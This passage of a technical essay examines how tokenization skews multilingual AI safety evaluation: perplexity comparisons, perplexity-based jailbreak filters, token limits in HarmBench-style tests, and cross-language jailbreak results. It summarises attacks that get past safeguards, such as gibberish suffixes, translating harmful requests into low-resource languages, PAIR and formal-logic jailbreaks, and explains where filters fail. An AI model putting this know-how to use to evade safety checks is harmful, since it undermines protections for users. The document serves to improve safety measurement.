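GPT-2's results could be a quirk of testing an English model on languages it never learned. For its main experiment, *Apples to Apples?* used 50 small models, each trained on a single language. The models covered ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish) and five vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 81,920 entries. The training text was parallel, with about 20 million words per language, mostly from film and television subtitles. No language had more training data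 than another or had to share a vocabulary.

The researchers scored all the models on FLORES-200 and checked whether text length predicted the rankings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | Length of the text in | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
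| Token-level surprisal | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | 0.89 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | tokens | −0.19 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence-level surprisal | characters | −0.38 |

Mean reciprocal rank is the only score in the table for which higher is better, so the first five rows all show that longer texts get better scores. Vocabulary size largely determined the three token-based rankings. Models with small vocabularies, which cut text into more pieces, ranked higher regardless of language. Perplexity therefore can't be used to compare models with different tokenizers, even in the same language. The pattern was the same on two other test sets, and in six larger models, each trained on about 400 million words of Arabic, Chinese or English.

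None of the correlations for sentence-level surprisal was statistically significant. This null result is fairly convincing for tokens, which had 50 data points. Bytes and characters had only ten, one per language. With ten points, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so −0.38 could still reflect a moderate relationship. The ten languages also exclude those with the most extreme premiums, such as Khmer, Amharic and Odia.

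The researchers then tested nine multilingual models, including BLOOM, an open model whose makers published the mix of languages in its training data. The data was 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese and less than 1% Arabic, with little or no Russian. If more data leads to better prediction, BLOOM should do best in English and worst in Russian. Instead, it did best in Russian by perplexity, and worst in Chinese by both bits per byte and bits per character, although Chinese had the second-largest share. Only sentence-level surprisal gave the expected order, and other models in the group showed the same pattern.

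### Does the wording of the translation matter?

Sentence-level surprisal isn't divided by text length, but comparing it across languages requires texts with the same content. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, doubt that parallel text can guarantee a fair comparison. A language model learns to predict strings of tokens, and two strings with the same meaning can differ in probability. If the result depends on which of several good translations the tester used, it is unclear what the comparison measures.

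Their test used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two independent translations and a paraphrase of each, worded as differently as possible. They trained small models on European Parliament proceedings and scored all five versions. They counted a sentence as inconsistent if its English score fell between the lowest and highest German scores, since the choice of German version would then determine which language looked easier. Between 47% and 52% of the sentences were inconsistent, depending on the metric and model.

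The averages were more consistent. English had an average token-level surprisal of 6.91, while the four German sets averaged between 6.43 and 6.64, so German looked easier whichever set a tester picked. Poelman and de Lhoneux then rearranged the German sentences, putting the lowest-scoring version of each in one set and the highest-scoring in another. The averages of the rearranged sets ran from 5.89 to 7.23, so German could look easier or harder than English, depending on the set.

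They also found that the choice of metric changes the ranking. On FLORES-200, Chinese was an outlier in bits per character. Two other metrics reduced that gap but made French an outlier, because its translations are long. One of them, bits per English character, divides a text's total surprisal by the length of its English version. The other is information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis proposed in 2024:

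$$\mathrm{IP}(L) = \frac{S(\text{English version})}{S(\text{version in } L)}$$

A value of 1 means that the model assigns the two versions the same probability. For GPT-2 and Russian, the figures above give 99 / 249, or 0.40. The ratio also rises if the model gets worse at English, as can happen when developers train an existing model further on another language. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) avoids this by taking the English figure from a separate, fixed English model.

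Both metrics are rescaled versions of sentence-level surprisal. The French result is therefore a reason to be cautious about that score too, because the model has more to predict when a translator uses more words.

*Apples to Apples?* attributes the conflicts between metrics mostly to what each one divides by, as the correlations suggest. The researchers argue that paraphrases are a poor test of the effect of wording because they often differ slightly in meaning. For example, "Do you know how to play chess?" asks about knowledge of the rules, while "Can you play chess?" might ask whether a board is available. They repeated the experiment with only the two independent translations and again built an easiest and a hardest German set. English had lower sentence-level surprisal than German in every set, but the choice of translation could change which language had the lower perplexity, mainly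 at the larger vocabulary sizes.

They also varied the number of sentences, drawing 15 random samples of each size. The ranking of English and German was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500.

Neither side has run the test that would settle this. Poelman and de Lhoneux divide surprisal by the number of tokens, so their reversals don't show that sentence-level surprisal would also reverse. The reply left out the paraphrases, and its appendix acknowledges that including them could put the easiest German set below English.

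The reply seems right about averages, though. To reproduce the reversal, a translator would have to choose the most predictable wording in nearly every sentence, which doesn't happen by accident. Older evidence from Bible translations also supports the reply. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) estimated how difficult 106 Bibles were for a model to predict. With a model that reads BPE tokens, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.076 across all the Bibles and 0.01 across four English versions. With a model that reads single characters, the figures were 0.063 and 0.03, so the translator mattered more there, but still less than the language.

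Even when translations are careful, languages may differ in how much information a sentence has to carry. A Turkish translator often has to choose a past-tense ending that shows whether the speaker witnessed the event, which English leaves open, and the model has to predict that choice. A higher total for Turkish could then partly reflect this extra information, as well as how well the model knows Turkish. *Apples to Apples?* accepts this limitation and argues that any comparison across languages shares it.

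The other problem is a shortage of good parallel text. FLORES-200 consists of ordinary informative prose, and carefully translated sets of harmful requests are much smaller. The Somali test described earlier has only 100 prompts, and with samples of that size, even English and German switched order from one sample to the next. Reliably ranking two languages with closer scores would probably take more than 500 sentences.

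Researchers who only want to track progress within each language don't need parallel text. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), a study of 250 languages, gives each language one fixed tokenizer and a tiny baseline model trained on a million tokens, then reports how much a larger model improves on that baseline. This shows how much a model gained from its training in Swahili, but not whether it is as good at Swahili as at French.

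### Filters that flag surprising prompts

Some automated attacks on chatbots add a string of gibberish to a harmful request. Gibberish is hard to predict, so a developer can use a small language model to compute the perplexity of each incoming prompt and block those above a threshold. Such a filter scores each prompt separately, so differences between languages or wordings don't average out as they might over 500 sentences.

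Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested perplexity as a way to detect attacks, using GPT-2 on about 1,400 machine-generated attacks and 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, and the researchers concluded that false alarms were a serious problem for a simple threshold. High scores on harmless text were especially common for single words and short phrases that contained non-English tokens, code, mathematics or misspellings. The researchers then built a classifier that uses both perplexity and the number of tokens in the prompt. It worked well on their data, but token counts also vary by language. GPT-2 needs about 110 tokens for a Russian sentence that takes 25 in English.

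The threshold is hard to set even for ordinary English text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set it at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter then flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, an English test set. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a single threshold may not suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

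What happens with a prompt in another language is less obvious than it looks. Unfamiliar text should surprise the scoring model and raise the perplexity, which would cause false alarms. But heavy splitting spreads the surprise over many easily predicted pieces and lowers the average. It follows from the formula that a text has a lower perplexity than its English version exactly when

$$\frac{S(\text{version in } L)}{S(\text{English version})} < \frac{n(\text{version in } L)}{n(\text{English version})}$$

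where n counts the tokens in each version. The right-hand side is the token premium. For Russian, GPT-2's total surprisal was 2.5 times the English figure and the premium was about 4.3, so perplexity fell. It also fell for Arabic (2.5 against 4.0) and Chinese (2.8 against 3.1), though for Chinese the two ratios were close.

This seems to contradict Alon and Kamfonas, who found high perplexity in prompts with non-English tokens. Length probably explains the difference. The first foreign letters in a prompt are hard to predict, and a short phrase ends before the model has made enough easy predictions to bring the average down. The FLORES-200 sentences are long enough for GPT-2 to adapt to the script. Languages in Latin script may behave differently. A tokenizer built for English cuts Somali into fragments of English words, so the premium is modest, but each fragment may still be hard to predict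 because the fragments can follow one another in many ways. I expect higher perplexity for such languages, but none of these experiments tested it.

Some filters compute perplexity over short windows so that they can detect a brief stretch of gibberish in a long prompt. *Baseline Defenses* uses windows of ten tokens. Ten tokens cover about eight words of English but only three letters of Hindi split into raw bytes, so the same setting checks very different amounts of text in the two languages.

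The direction of the error also depends on the filter's rule. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter it distributes, describes one rule that flags a prompt if the perplexity of its beginning or end is above 1,845.65, and another that divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. Artificially low perplexity makes the first rule less likely to flag a prompt and the second more likely. If length is measured in characters, then at GPT-2's average perplexities in the table above, the second rule would flag a Russian prompt at about 850 characters and an English one at about 4,500. These lengths are only illustrative because NVIDIA uses a larger version of GPT-2 and perplexity changes with a text's length and topic.

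NVIDIA reports false-alarm rates of 0.04% for the first rule and 7.44% for the second on its own test data. It says both are intended only for English and will produce "significantly more false positives on non-English text". Neither NVIDIA nor Alon and Kamfonas report rates by language. A developer could measure these rates by running the filter on harmless parallel prompts and counting the alarms in each language. Without those counts, the developer can't treat a high alarm rate in Hindi as a sign that Hindi speakers send more attacks.

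### Bias tests that compare two sentences

Likelihood-based bias tests give a model two versions of a sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and record which version the model assigns a higher probability. Some tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, score two ready-made answers in a similar way. Using the same language for both versions removes part of the tokenization problem, but that part returns when a tester compares results between languages.

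Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten open models on 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages. The stereotype score was

$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell^+}}{e^{\ell^+} + e^{\ell^-}}$$

where ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token of the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions. A score of 0.5 means no preference. If both versions have n tokens and the stereotyped one is ahead by d nats in total, the formula simplifies to

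$$SS = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/n}}$$

Splitting text into more tokens therefore pushes the score towards 0.5. With a lead of 3 nats, the score is 0.537 at 20 tokens and 0.512 at 60. The model's preference is the same in both cases, but the model looks much less biased in the language with more tokens.

Kumar's averages fit this effect, but the scores of individual items suggest that splitting is not the whole explanation. The English average was 0.536, and all 70 combinations of model and language came out lower, with Hindi at 0.506. Rewording the English items typically moved a model's average by only 0.008. Splitting would also have moved the scores of individual items closer to 0.5, but Kumar found that they stayed about as far from it as in English. The items leaned in a different pattern than in English, and opposite leanings cancelled out in the average. An item's English score correlated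 at only 0.23 with its score in translation, compared with 0.48 when the item was reworded in English. Kumar concludes that a lower average is not evidence of a fairer model.

*Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) adds up the log-probabilities without dividing, which avoids this shrinkage. However, the sum tends to be higher for the shorter version when the two differ in length, for example because one group's name is rarer and takes more words.

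A score near "no preference" can also mean that the model didn't understand the sentences. For *AmchiBias*, Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026) wrote 313 sentence pairs about communities in the Indian state of Goa, in English and Konkani. They tested five models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Most showed strong stereotypes in English and almost none in Konkani. Based on a check of whether the models could handle the language at all, the researchers attributed the Konkani result to poor understanding.

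They also had to correct for words being split into several tokens. The usual method hides one token at a time, so if a community's name takes three tokens, the two visible ones make the third easy to guess, and a rare name looks more probable than it should. Their version hides each token together with any later tokens of the same word.

Lerner and Yvon avoid comparing raw scores between languages. They measured how well ten models predicted texts by political parties, reasoning that a fair model should predict all parties equally well. Within each language, they ranked five families of parties by bits per character, gave 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst, and averaged the points over ten languages. With an even-handed model, every family would average 2 points. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalist and radical right parties between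 0.4 and 0.8. The ranks can be compared across languages because each is based on texts in one language, but they don't measure whether the gap between parties is larger in Portuguese or in German.

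## What a fixed token limit does to a safety test

When a safety test has a model generate a response, the judge sees only what the model wrote before reaching the token limit. This limit is the T in HarmBench's formula for attack success rate (ASR), so every ASR is measured at a particular token limit.

Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that earlier jailbreak studies used at least nine different set-ups and no standard token limit (T). When they varied T, results changed by up to 30% (presumably percentage points) under phrase matching, which only looks for stock refusals. They set T to 512 to stabilize the results and replaced phrase matching with a model judge that they describe as less sensitive to length.

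If a phrase-matching judge searches the whole response, raising T can only lower the ASR or leave it unchanged. In HarmBench, the model always picks its most probable next token, so a longer run only adds text to the end of a shorter one. A refusal phrase that appears within the first 100 tokens is therefore still there at 500.

A year after HarmBench, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the field still had no consistent standard for token limits. Some researchers fixed the number of tokens the tested model generates, and others fixed the number the judge reads. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compared limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens on 15 models and chose 2,048, which gave the highest attack success rate, although the rate varied little across that range.

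### The same limit holds less content

A limit of T tokens holds about as much content as

$$E = \frac{T}{P}$$

tokens of English, where P is the token premium. At a premium of 4, 512 tokens hold what 128 tokens hold in English. The table applies this to Khmer, using the premiums that Serval measured on news text.

| Tokenizer | Khmer premium | English tokens' worth of content in 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
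| Gemma 3 | 2.43 | 211 |
| OpenAI o200k | 3.24 | 158 |
| DeepSeek | 6.46 | 79 |
| Llama 3 | 8.50 | 60 |
| Tekken | 14.32 | 36 |

Thirty-six tokens hold fewer than 30 English words. In a Khmer test at HarmBench's standard setting, the judge would receive a long paragraph from Gemma 3 and little more than a sentence from a Mistral model, so the limit also distorts comparisons between models tested in Khmer.

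These are estimates, because premiums are measured on translated text and a model's answer in Khmer is not a translation of its answer in English. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which gave models the same school-test questions in 43 languages, found that Claude needed 2.71 times as many tokens to read the questions in Thai as in English, but only 2.01 times as many to answer them. A model may also answer a Khmer request in English, in which case the limit allows as much text as it does in the English test.

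### Why the error can go either way

Suppose a model gives two responses to harmful requests. In the first, it discusses the topic harmlessly and declines after 200 tokens. In the second, it has written out the complete harmful content by token 300. In a language with a premium of 4, the same refusal comes at token 800 and the harmful content ends at token 1,200, so a 512-token limit cuts off both.

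| Response | Judge's rule | English | Premium of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines after 200 tokens | No refusal phrase | Failure | Success |
| Completes harmful content by token 300 | No refusal phrase | Success | Success |
| Declines after 200 tokens | Complete harmful content | Failure | Failure |
| Completes harmful content by token 300 | Complete harmful content | Success | Failure |

In English, the attack success rate (ASR) is 50% under both judges. In the other language, it is 100% under the phrase-matching judge and 0% under the judge that requires complete content, although the model behaves the same way in both languages.

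More generally, let r be the position of the first refusal phrase in the English version of a response, and h the position by which the harmful content is complete. Either can be infinite if the event never happens. If the responses in the two languages differ only in token count, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{phrase}} = \Pr\left(r > \frac{T}{P}\right), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{content}} = \Pr\left(h \le \frac{T}{P}\right)$$

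As the premium grows, T/P shrinks, so the first rate can only rise and the second can only fall.

Most judges lie somewhere between these two. HarmBench counts attempts as successes, so a half-finished answer can qualify, but it excludes vague or very short ones and requires actual code when the request is for code. It should therefore undercount successes only when the limit cuts the response before the model has written anything substantial. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tends to overcount them. It translates non-English responses into English and counts as a success anything that its model judge doesn't classify as a refusal, so a response whose late refusal was cut off would probably count as a success. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a method for making models safer while they generate text, still uses phrase matching to measure refusal rates, alongside a judge's scores.

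Over-refusal scores have the same problem. If the token limit cuts off a response before it refuses a harmless request, a phrase-matching test misses the refusal, and the model looks more helpful in languages with high tokenization premiums. Combined with an inflated ASR on harmful requests, this would make a cautious model look permissive on both measures.

The limit's effect depends on where refusals and harmful content usually appear in a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that refusals often open with words like "I cannot" or "I apologize". An opening that takes five tokens in English would take about 72 at Tekken's Khmer premium, well within the 512-token limit. The limit should therefore cause phrase matching to fail mainly on responses that engage with the request before declining. Harmful content takes more tokens than a refusal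 opening, so the limit affects a judge that looks for harmful content more.

An English test at several lengths can indicate how large the error might be. If the ASR in English is nearly the same at 256 and 2,048 tokens, as the results in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* suggest, then a limit of 2,048 should be long enough for languages with premiums of up to 8, because 2,048 / 8 = 256. By the same reasoning, a limit of 512 should be long enough only for premiums of up to 2. These limits are derived rather than tested, because none of these studies varied T in a jailbreak test and compared the effect between languages.

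### Toxicity tests and the first few tokens

Tests for toxic (rude or abusive) text often use much shorter limits. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) gave models the openings of toxic passages in 17 languages and had them write 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. The tokenizer of Llama 3, one of the models tested, has a Hindi premium of 2.63, so 20 tokens of Hindi hold about as much content as six English words, compared with about 15 words for 20 tokens of English. The model therefore has less room to write something abusive in Hindi.

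Li and colleagues' main finding holds despite this problem. They trained models on English examples to prefer harmless continuations, and the share of prompts for which the small model mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. The token limit was the same before and after training, so it does not explain the fall. Comparisons between languages are less reliable. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and the researchers attribute this to a weaker match between the model's internal representations of those languages and of English. Shorter continuations with less toxicity to remove could also contribute.

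A limit of 512 tokens helps, but may not be enough. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used that limit in 17 languages, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's continuations averaged 524 characters. The model's tokenizer fits nearly five characters of English into a token, so 512 tokens hold about 2,500 characters of English. Hindi needs 4.78 times as many tokens for the same content, so in Hindi the limit holds the equivalent of roughly 520 English characters, and a continuation of average length would barely fit.

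There is some evidence that length affects toxicity scores, but it comes from comparing different models. Bloomz-560m had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models, and Jain and colleagues suspected this was because its continuations were poor and averaged only 96 characters. If cutting text lowers the score, Hindi, which was among the most toxic languages for every model they compared, might score even higher without the token limit. But a cut can also raise the score of a continuation that opens with an insult and is milder after that. The size and direction of the effect in each language can only be inferred until someone scores the same continuations at several lengths.

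Tests that measure only the first few tokens of a response have an even tighter limit. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared models' token probabilities before and after safety training and found much larger differences at the first few tokens than at later ones. Models without safety training were also likely to give a safe answer when forced to begin with a refusal phrase. A tester might conclude that the first few tokens are enough to tell whether a model will refuse.

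In another language, the same number of tokens may not cover even the first word. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) lists the tokens that most often open refusals in several languages. In English, German, Russian and Chinese, they include the word for "I". In Korean, they include 죄, which is the first syllable of an apology and also the word for "crime". If a tokenizer splits Devanagari into raw bytes, every response that opens in Hindi starts with the byte E0, whether the model refuses or complies. The list shows that opening tokens differ between languages, but it doesn't measure how much of a refusal a fixed number of tokens covers, so the resulting error is again inferred, not measured.

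A test that checks only a fixed number of tokens at the start of a response can miss the refusal decision, even in English. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it answers. The differences between the trained and untrained versions are spread over that assessment and peak near the token that states the decision. To compare such models across languages, a tester would have to find the decision in each response instead of counting tokens from the start.

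### Limits on what a judge or model can read

A judge with its own token limit adds a second cut, made with a second tokenizer. If the judge reads at most J tokens, it sees about

$$\min\left(\frac{T}{P_{\text{model}}},\ \frac{J}{P_{\text{judge}}}\right)$$

If the judge model also has a token limit, it may read only part of the response. Suppose both limits are 512 tokens, and the response's language needs twice as many tokens as English in the tested model's tokenizer and four times as many in the judge's. The tested model can write the equivalent of 256 English tokens, but the judge reads only the first half. A published limit of 512 tokens would not reveal this.

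*GenTel-Safe* (2024) measured how such a limit affects programs that screen prompts for attacks. It gave several detectors 128, 256, 384 or 512 tokens of each prompt. On jailbreak prompts, some did worse at 256 than at 128, and most improved substantially at 384. Results changed little at 512, because 384 tokens already covered most of the jailbreak templates. In a language with a premium of 4, 512 tokens hold only as much text as 128 do in English. A detector that looks well tuned in English at 512 tokens could therefore perform in that language as if it were limited to 128. This is an inference from the effect of prompt length, because the experiment didn't compare languages.

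A context window, which limits how many tokens a model can handle at once, also holds less text in a high-premium language. The cross-language evidence concerns usefulness, as with the Telugu and Amharic articles that left too little room for worked examples in ChatGPT's window. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) gives room for longer queries and documents as one reason for building a tokenizer for the 24 official languages of the European Union. The effect on safety is only inferred, and it could be good or bad. A jailbreak that relies on a long series of examples can fit fewer of them in a high-premium language. But a long conversation also fills the window sooner, and if the software then drops the oldest text, the developer's safety instructions may be among the first text removed. Neither effect should matter for a short request to a current model with a very large window.

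### Reasoning budgets

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning usually counts towards the limit. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns no answer. A judge that checks for harmful content would count that as safe, while a judge that checks for refusal phrases would find none and count it as a successful attack.

Only this kind of limit has a direct comparison between languages, and that comparison measures accuracy, not safety. *Mind the Cap* (2026) used MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and found that the gap in measured reasoning ability between languages changes with the output limit. It recommends using several limits to test methods that aim to close the gap.

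A model can do worse when its reasoning is cut short than when it doesn't reason at all. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was given half the usual token budget and solved 53% of problems without reasoning, but only 17% when the budget cut its reasoning short. Grok was still 80–90% accurate at 30% of the budget. If a model reasoned in a language with a token premium of 2 and took the same steps as in English, the premium would effectively halve its budget too.

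However, models often don't take the same steps in different languages. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) counted the reasoning steps of R1-Qwen-14B, which don't depend on the tokenizer. On the school problems, the model averaged 11.2 steps in English and 32.6 in Swahili. On much harder competition problems, it took more steps in English (231.8) than in Swahili (95.7). *EfficientXLang* (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 used fewer tokens when it reasoned in other languages than in English, and its reasoning was still shorter after translation into English. But *mmPISA-bench* found that Claude always used the fewest tokens in English.

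A model may also reason in a different language from the question. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained models to reason in Greek instead of English. Greek text takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens as English, but the training also changed how much the models wrote. Afterward, Qwen used a third as many tokens as before, NemotronH about the same number, and gpt-oss 1.6 times as many. Testers therefore can't use a language's token premium to predict how often a reasoning model will hit the limit, and have to count how often it does.

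### Scaling the limit, raising it or reporting the cuts

The most direct correction is to multiply the English limit by each language's premium. To match 512 tokens of English, a Khmer test would allow about 1,240 tokens with Gemma 3 and 7,330 with Tekken. This is easy to apply and adds few tokens for low-premium languages. But it relies on an average premium measured on other texts. Published premiums for the same language and tokenizer can differ by a factor of two, as those for Vietnamese do, and Claude's Thai answers had a lower premium than the questions. If the model replies in English, the scaled limit gives it several times as much room as it had in the English test, so the limit is too generous instead of too strict.

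Testers can avoid choosing a premium by setting the limit so high that almost every response finishes before reaching it. *How I Aligned Your Model* allowed 8,192 tokens in its tests of up to 60 languages. Even at Tekken's premium for Khmer, that limit would fit as much text as about 570 tokens do in English, which is more than HarmBench allows in English. The limit may still be too low for reasoning models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that average use on four reasoning benchmarks, with a limit of 256,000 tokens, ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus.

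In that study, the researchers generated each response once under a generous limit, then cut the saved text at 1,000, 2,000 and further lengths up to 32,000 tokens and scored it at each length. A safety tester could do the same to plot the ASR against T in every language without random differences between runs.

Long limits add more computation when a test needs many responses. Beyer and colleagues give the example of PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another's safeguards. At 500 tokens per response, PAIR can take 60,000 generation steps for a single request. At 8,192 tokens, the maximum would be about 980,000, although most responses would stop earlier. A tester could use the short limit while searching for a successful prompt and the long one for the final scores.

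Raising the token limit does not help when a model repeats itself forever. For one of its two sets of prompts, *How I Aligned Your Model* therefore excluded loops, empty replies and unfinished reasoning before judging, and reported that 85% to 99.9% of responses remained, depending on the model. Apertus-70B looped on most of the Amharic prompts. The researchers warn that the responses left in such cases are not a random sample.

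The third remedy is to report how often the limit cut a response. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) defines the truncation rate as the probability that a model's full output would be longer than the budget. Call this rate ρ. If the tester counts truncated responses as they stand, the error in the ASR is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{full}} = \rho\,(s_{\text{cut}} - s_{\text{full}})$$

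where s_cut is the share of truncated responses that the judge counts as successes, and s_full is the share it would count if it saw them in full. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't be larger than ρ in either direction. If the limit cuts 2% of the English responses and 3% of the Khmer ones, truncation can change the language gap by at most five percentage points. If it cuts 60% of the Khmer responses, the comparison is nearly worthless without longer outputs.

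Testers can calculate a similar bound when they exclude unfinished responses. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, GPT-OSS-20B finished its reasoning on only 76% of the harmless prompts and refused 45.1% of those. Its refusal rate on the full set could be anywhere from about 34%, if it would have refused none of the remaining prompts, to about 58%, if it would have refused all of them.

Reporting the share of responses that the limit cut off in each language takes almost no effort, but it only shows how large the error could be. A generous limit removes most of the error, so the best choice is to do both. When long outputs are too expensive, testers can reasonably scale the limit by each language's token premium instead, provided they still report how many responses were cut off in each language.

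### Real products have token limits too

One could object that equal token limits are realistic. Developers who cap a chatbot's answers usually set one limit for all languages, so Khmer speakers also receive less text in actual use. If the limit cuts off an answer before the dangerous part, less harm reaches the user, and a lower ASR in Khmer is correct.

This objection is fair for a particular product if the test uses that product's limit and a judge that looks for harmful content. It doesn't justify 512 tokens as a general standard, because Mazeika and colleagues chose that limit to stabilise their results, not to match any service. Beyer and colleagues argue that judging the complete response is the most realistic option, because people mostly use chatbots without tight limits. The objection also doesn't justify phrase matching, because the ASR rises when a limit removes a late refusal,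 even though the user has received nothing harmful.

A token limit is also a weak safeguard. The user can often ask the model to continue, and anyone who runs an open model can choose a different limit. If ASR is low only because responses were cut off, the product delivered little harmful text in one reply, but the model may have been just as willing to help as in English. To measure both the model's willingness and what the product delivers, a developer can score the saved responses twice, first in full and then cut at the product's limit.

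## What jailbreak tests have found across languages

The language gap is a model's attack success rate (ASR) in a given language minus its ASR in English on the same requests. Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported large gaps. Newer studies have found large gaps in some models and almost none in others, and a few models are easier to attack in English.

### The first results

In the best-known result, from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 papers, gives 79% as the success rate of simply translating a request, which is easy to misread.

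The 79% combines several low-resource languages. A request counts as a success if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of them, so the figure describes an attacker who tries them all. If each of k languages succeeds on a share p of the requests, independently of the others, the combined rate is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If success in each language were independent, four languages with an ASR of 32% each would reach a combined 79%. In practice, a request that works in one language is more likely to work in another, so the average rate behind a combined 79% would probably be higher than 32%. It would still be well below 79% unless the same requests succeeded in every language.

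Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, considered both ordinary users who happen to write in another language and attackers who choose one on purpose. They found harmful output was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Later researchers have often reused their test set, MultiJail, which has 315 prompts with human translations. Shen and colleagues (2024) also found that models were less safe in low-resource languages and followed instructions less reliably.

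Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from the 50 papers they reviewed that a safety gap persists, and that African languages have especially few safety tests. They also cite an earlier review of nearly 300 publications, which found a growing gap in how much attention safety researchers pay to different languages. That finding doesn't show that the models themselves are getting less safe outside English.

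### Five-turn conversations

Most tests send a model one request and judge one answer. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, instead had a second model hold a five-turn conversation with the model being tested. They tested six models in seven languages with 1,485 opening prompts. A program translated each message between English and the conversation's language, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the English version. They counted a conversation as a successful attack if any of the five responses was unsafe.

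The average attack success rate (ASR) was 40.93% in English, 48.72% across Spanish, French and German, and 68.46% in what the paper calls non-Latin-alphabet languages. These were Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, but 68.46% is the average for Hindi and Japanese alone. Including Arabic lowers it to 65.3%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion, since all six models had a higher ASR in each of these three languages than in English.

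The European languages were less consistent. Llama 3.1 70B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.47% in English and 37.44% in French, and Mistral Large 2 was slightly safer in Spanish than in English. Among the bigger models, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap. Its ASR was 27.00% in English, the lowest of the six, and 65.37% in Japanese. Meta doesn't officially support Japanese in that model, but the model can still converse in it.

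The gap also grew during the conversation. Without the two smallest models, the ASR rose from 21% after the first turn to 36% after the fifth in English, and from 34% to 62% in Japanese, widening the gap from 13 to 26 percentage points. Singhania and colleagues suspect that developers' safety training data consists mostly of short English conversations. In any language, models that refused the opening prompt usually resisted later prompts too, with an ASR averaging only 6.64% for the rest of the conversation.

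When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe content, the rates were four to five times lower, but the non-Latin-alphabet languages were still the least safe. Machine translation seems to have mattered less, since machine and human translations of the MultiJail prompts gave first-turn rates within five points of each other. The difference was clearest in Bengali.

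### Plain requests and jailbreaks

A model can be safer in English than in other languages when requests are plain, but less safe in English when they are put in a jailbreak. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages on the 200 standard HarmBench requests and 520 requests from the older AdvBench. They sent each request plainly and in two published jailbreaks, one that restates the request in formal logic and one that surrounds it with adversarial instructions. GPT-4o judged the responses in their original language.

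The table shows HarmBench results averaged over the six models. The high-resource languages are English, Spanish, German and Chinese; the medium-resource languages are Arabic, Turkish and Korean; and the low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Requests | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.0% | 16.0% | 27.6% |
| Formal logic | 52.0% | 51.4% | 36.8% |
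| Adversarial instructions | 62.0% | 66.3% | 64.5% |

For plain requests, the attack success rate (ASR) in low-resource languages was more than three times that in high-resource ones, close to Deng and colleagues' finding. With the logic jailbreak, the order reversed, and English went from one of the safest languages to the least safe. Atil and colleagues ranked the languages within each model and report a reversal for both jailbreaks. But in the average rates, the second jailbreak mostly removed the gap, and English was still among the safer languages, with an ASR of 59.3%.

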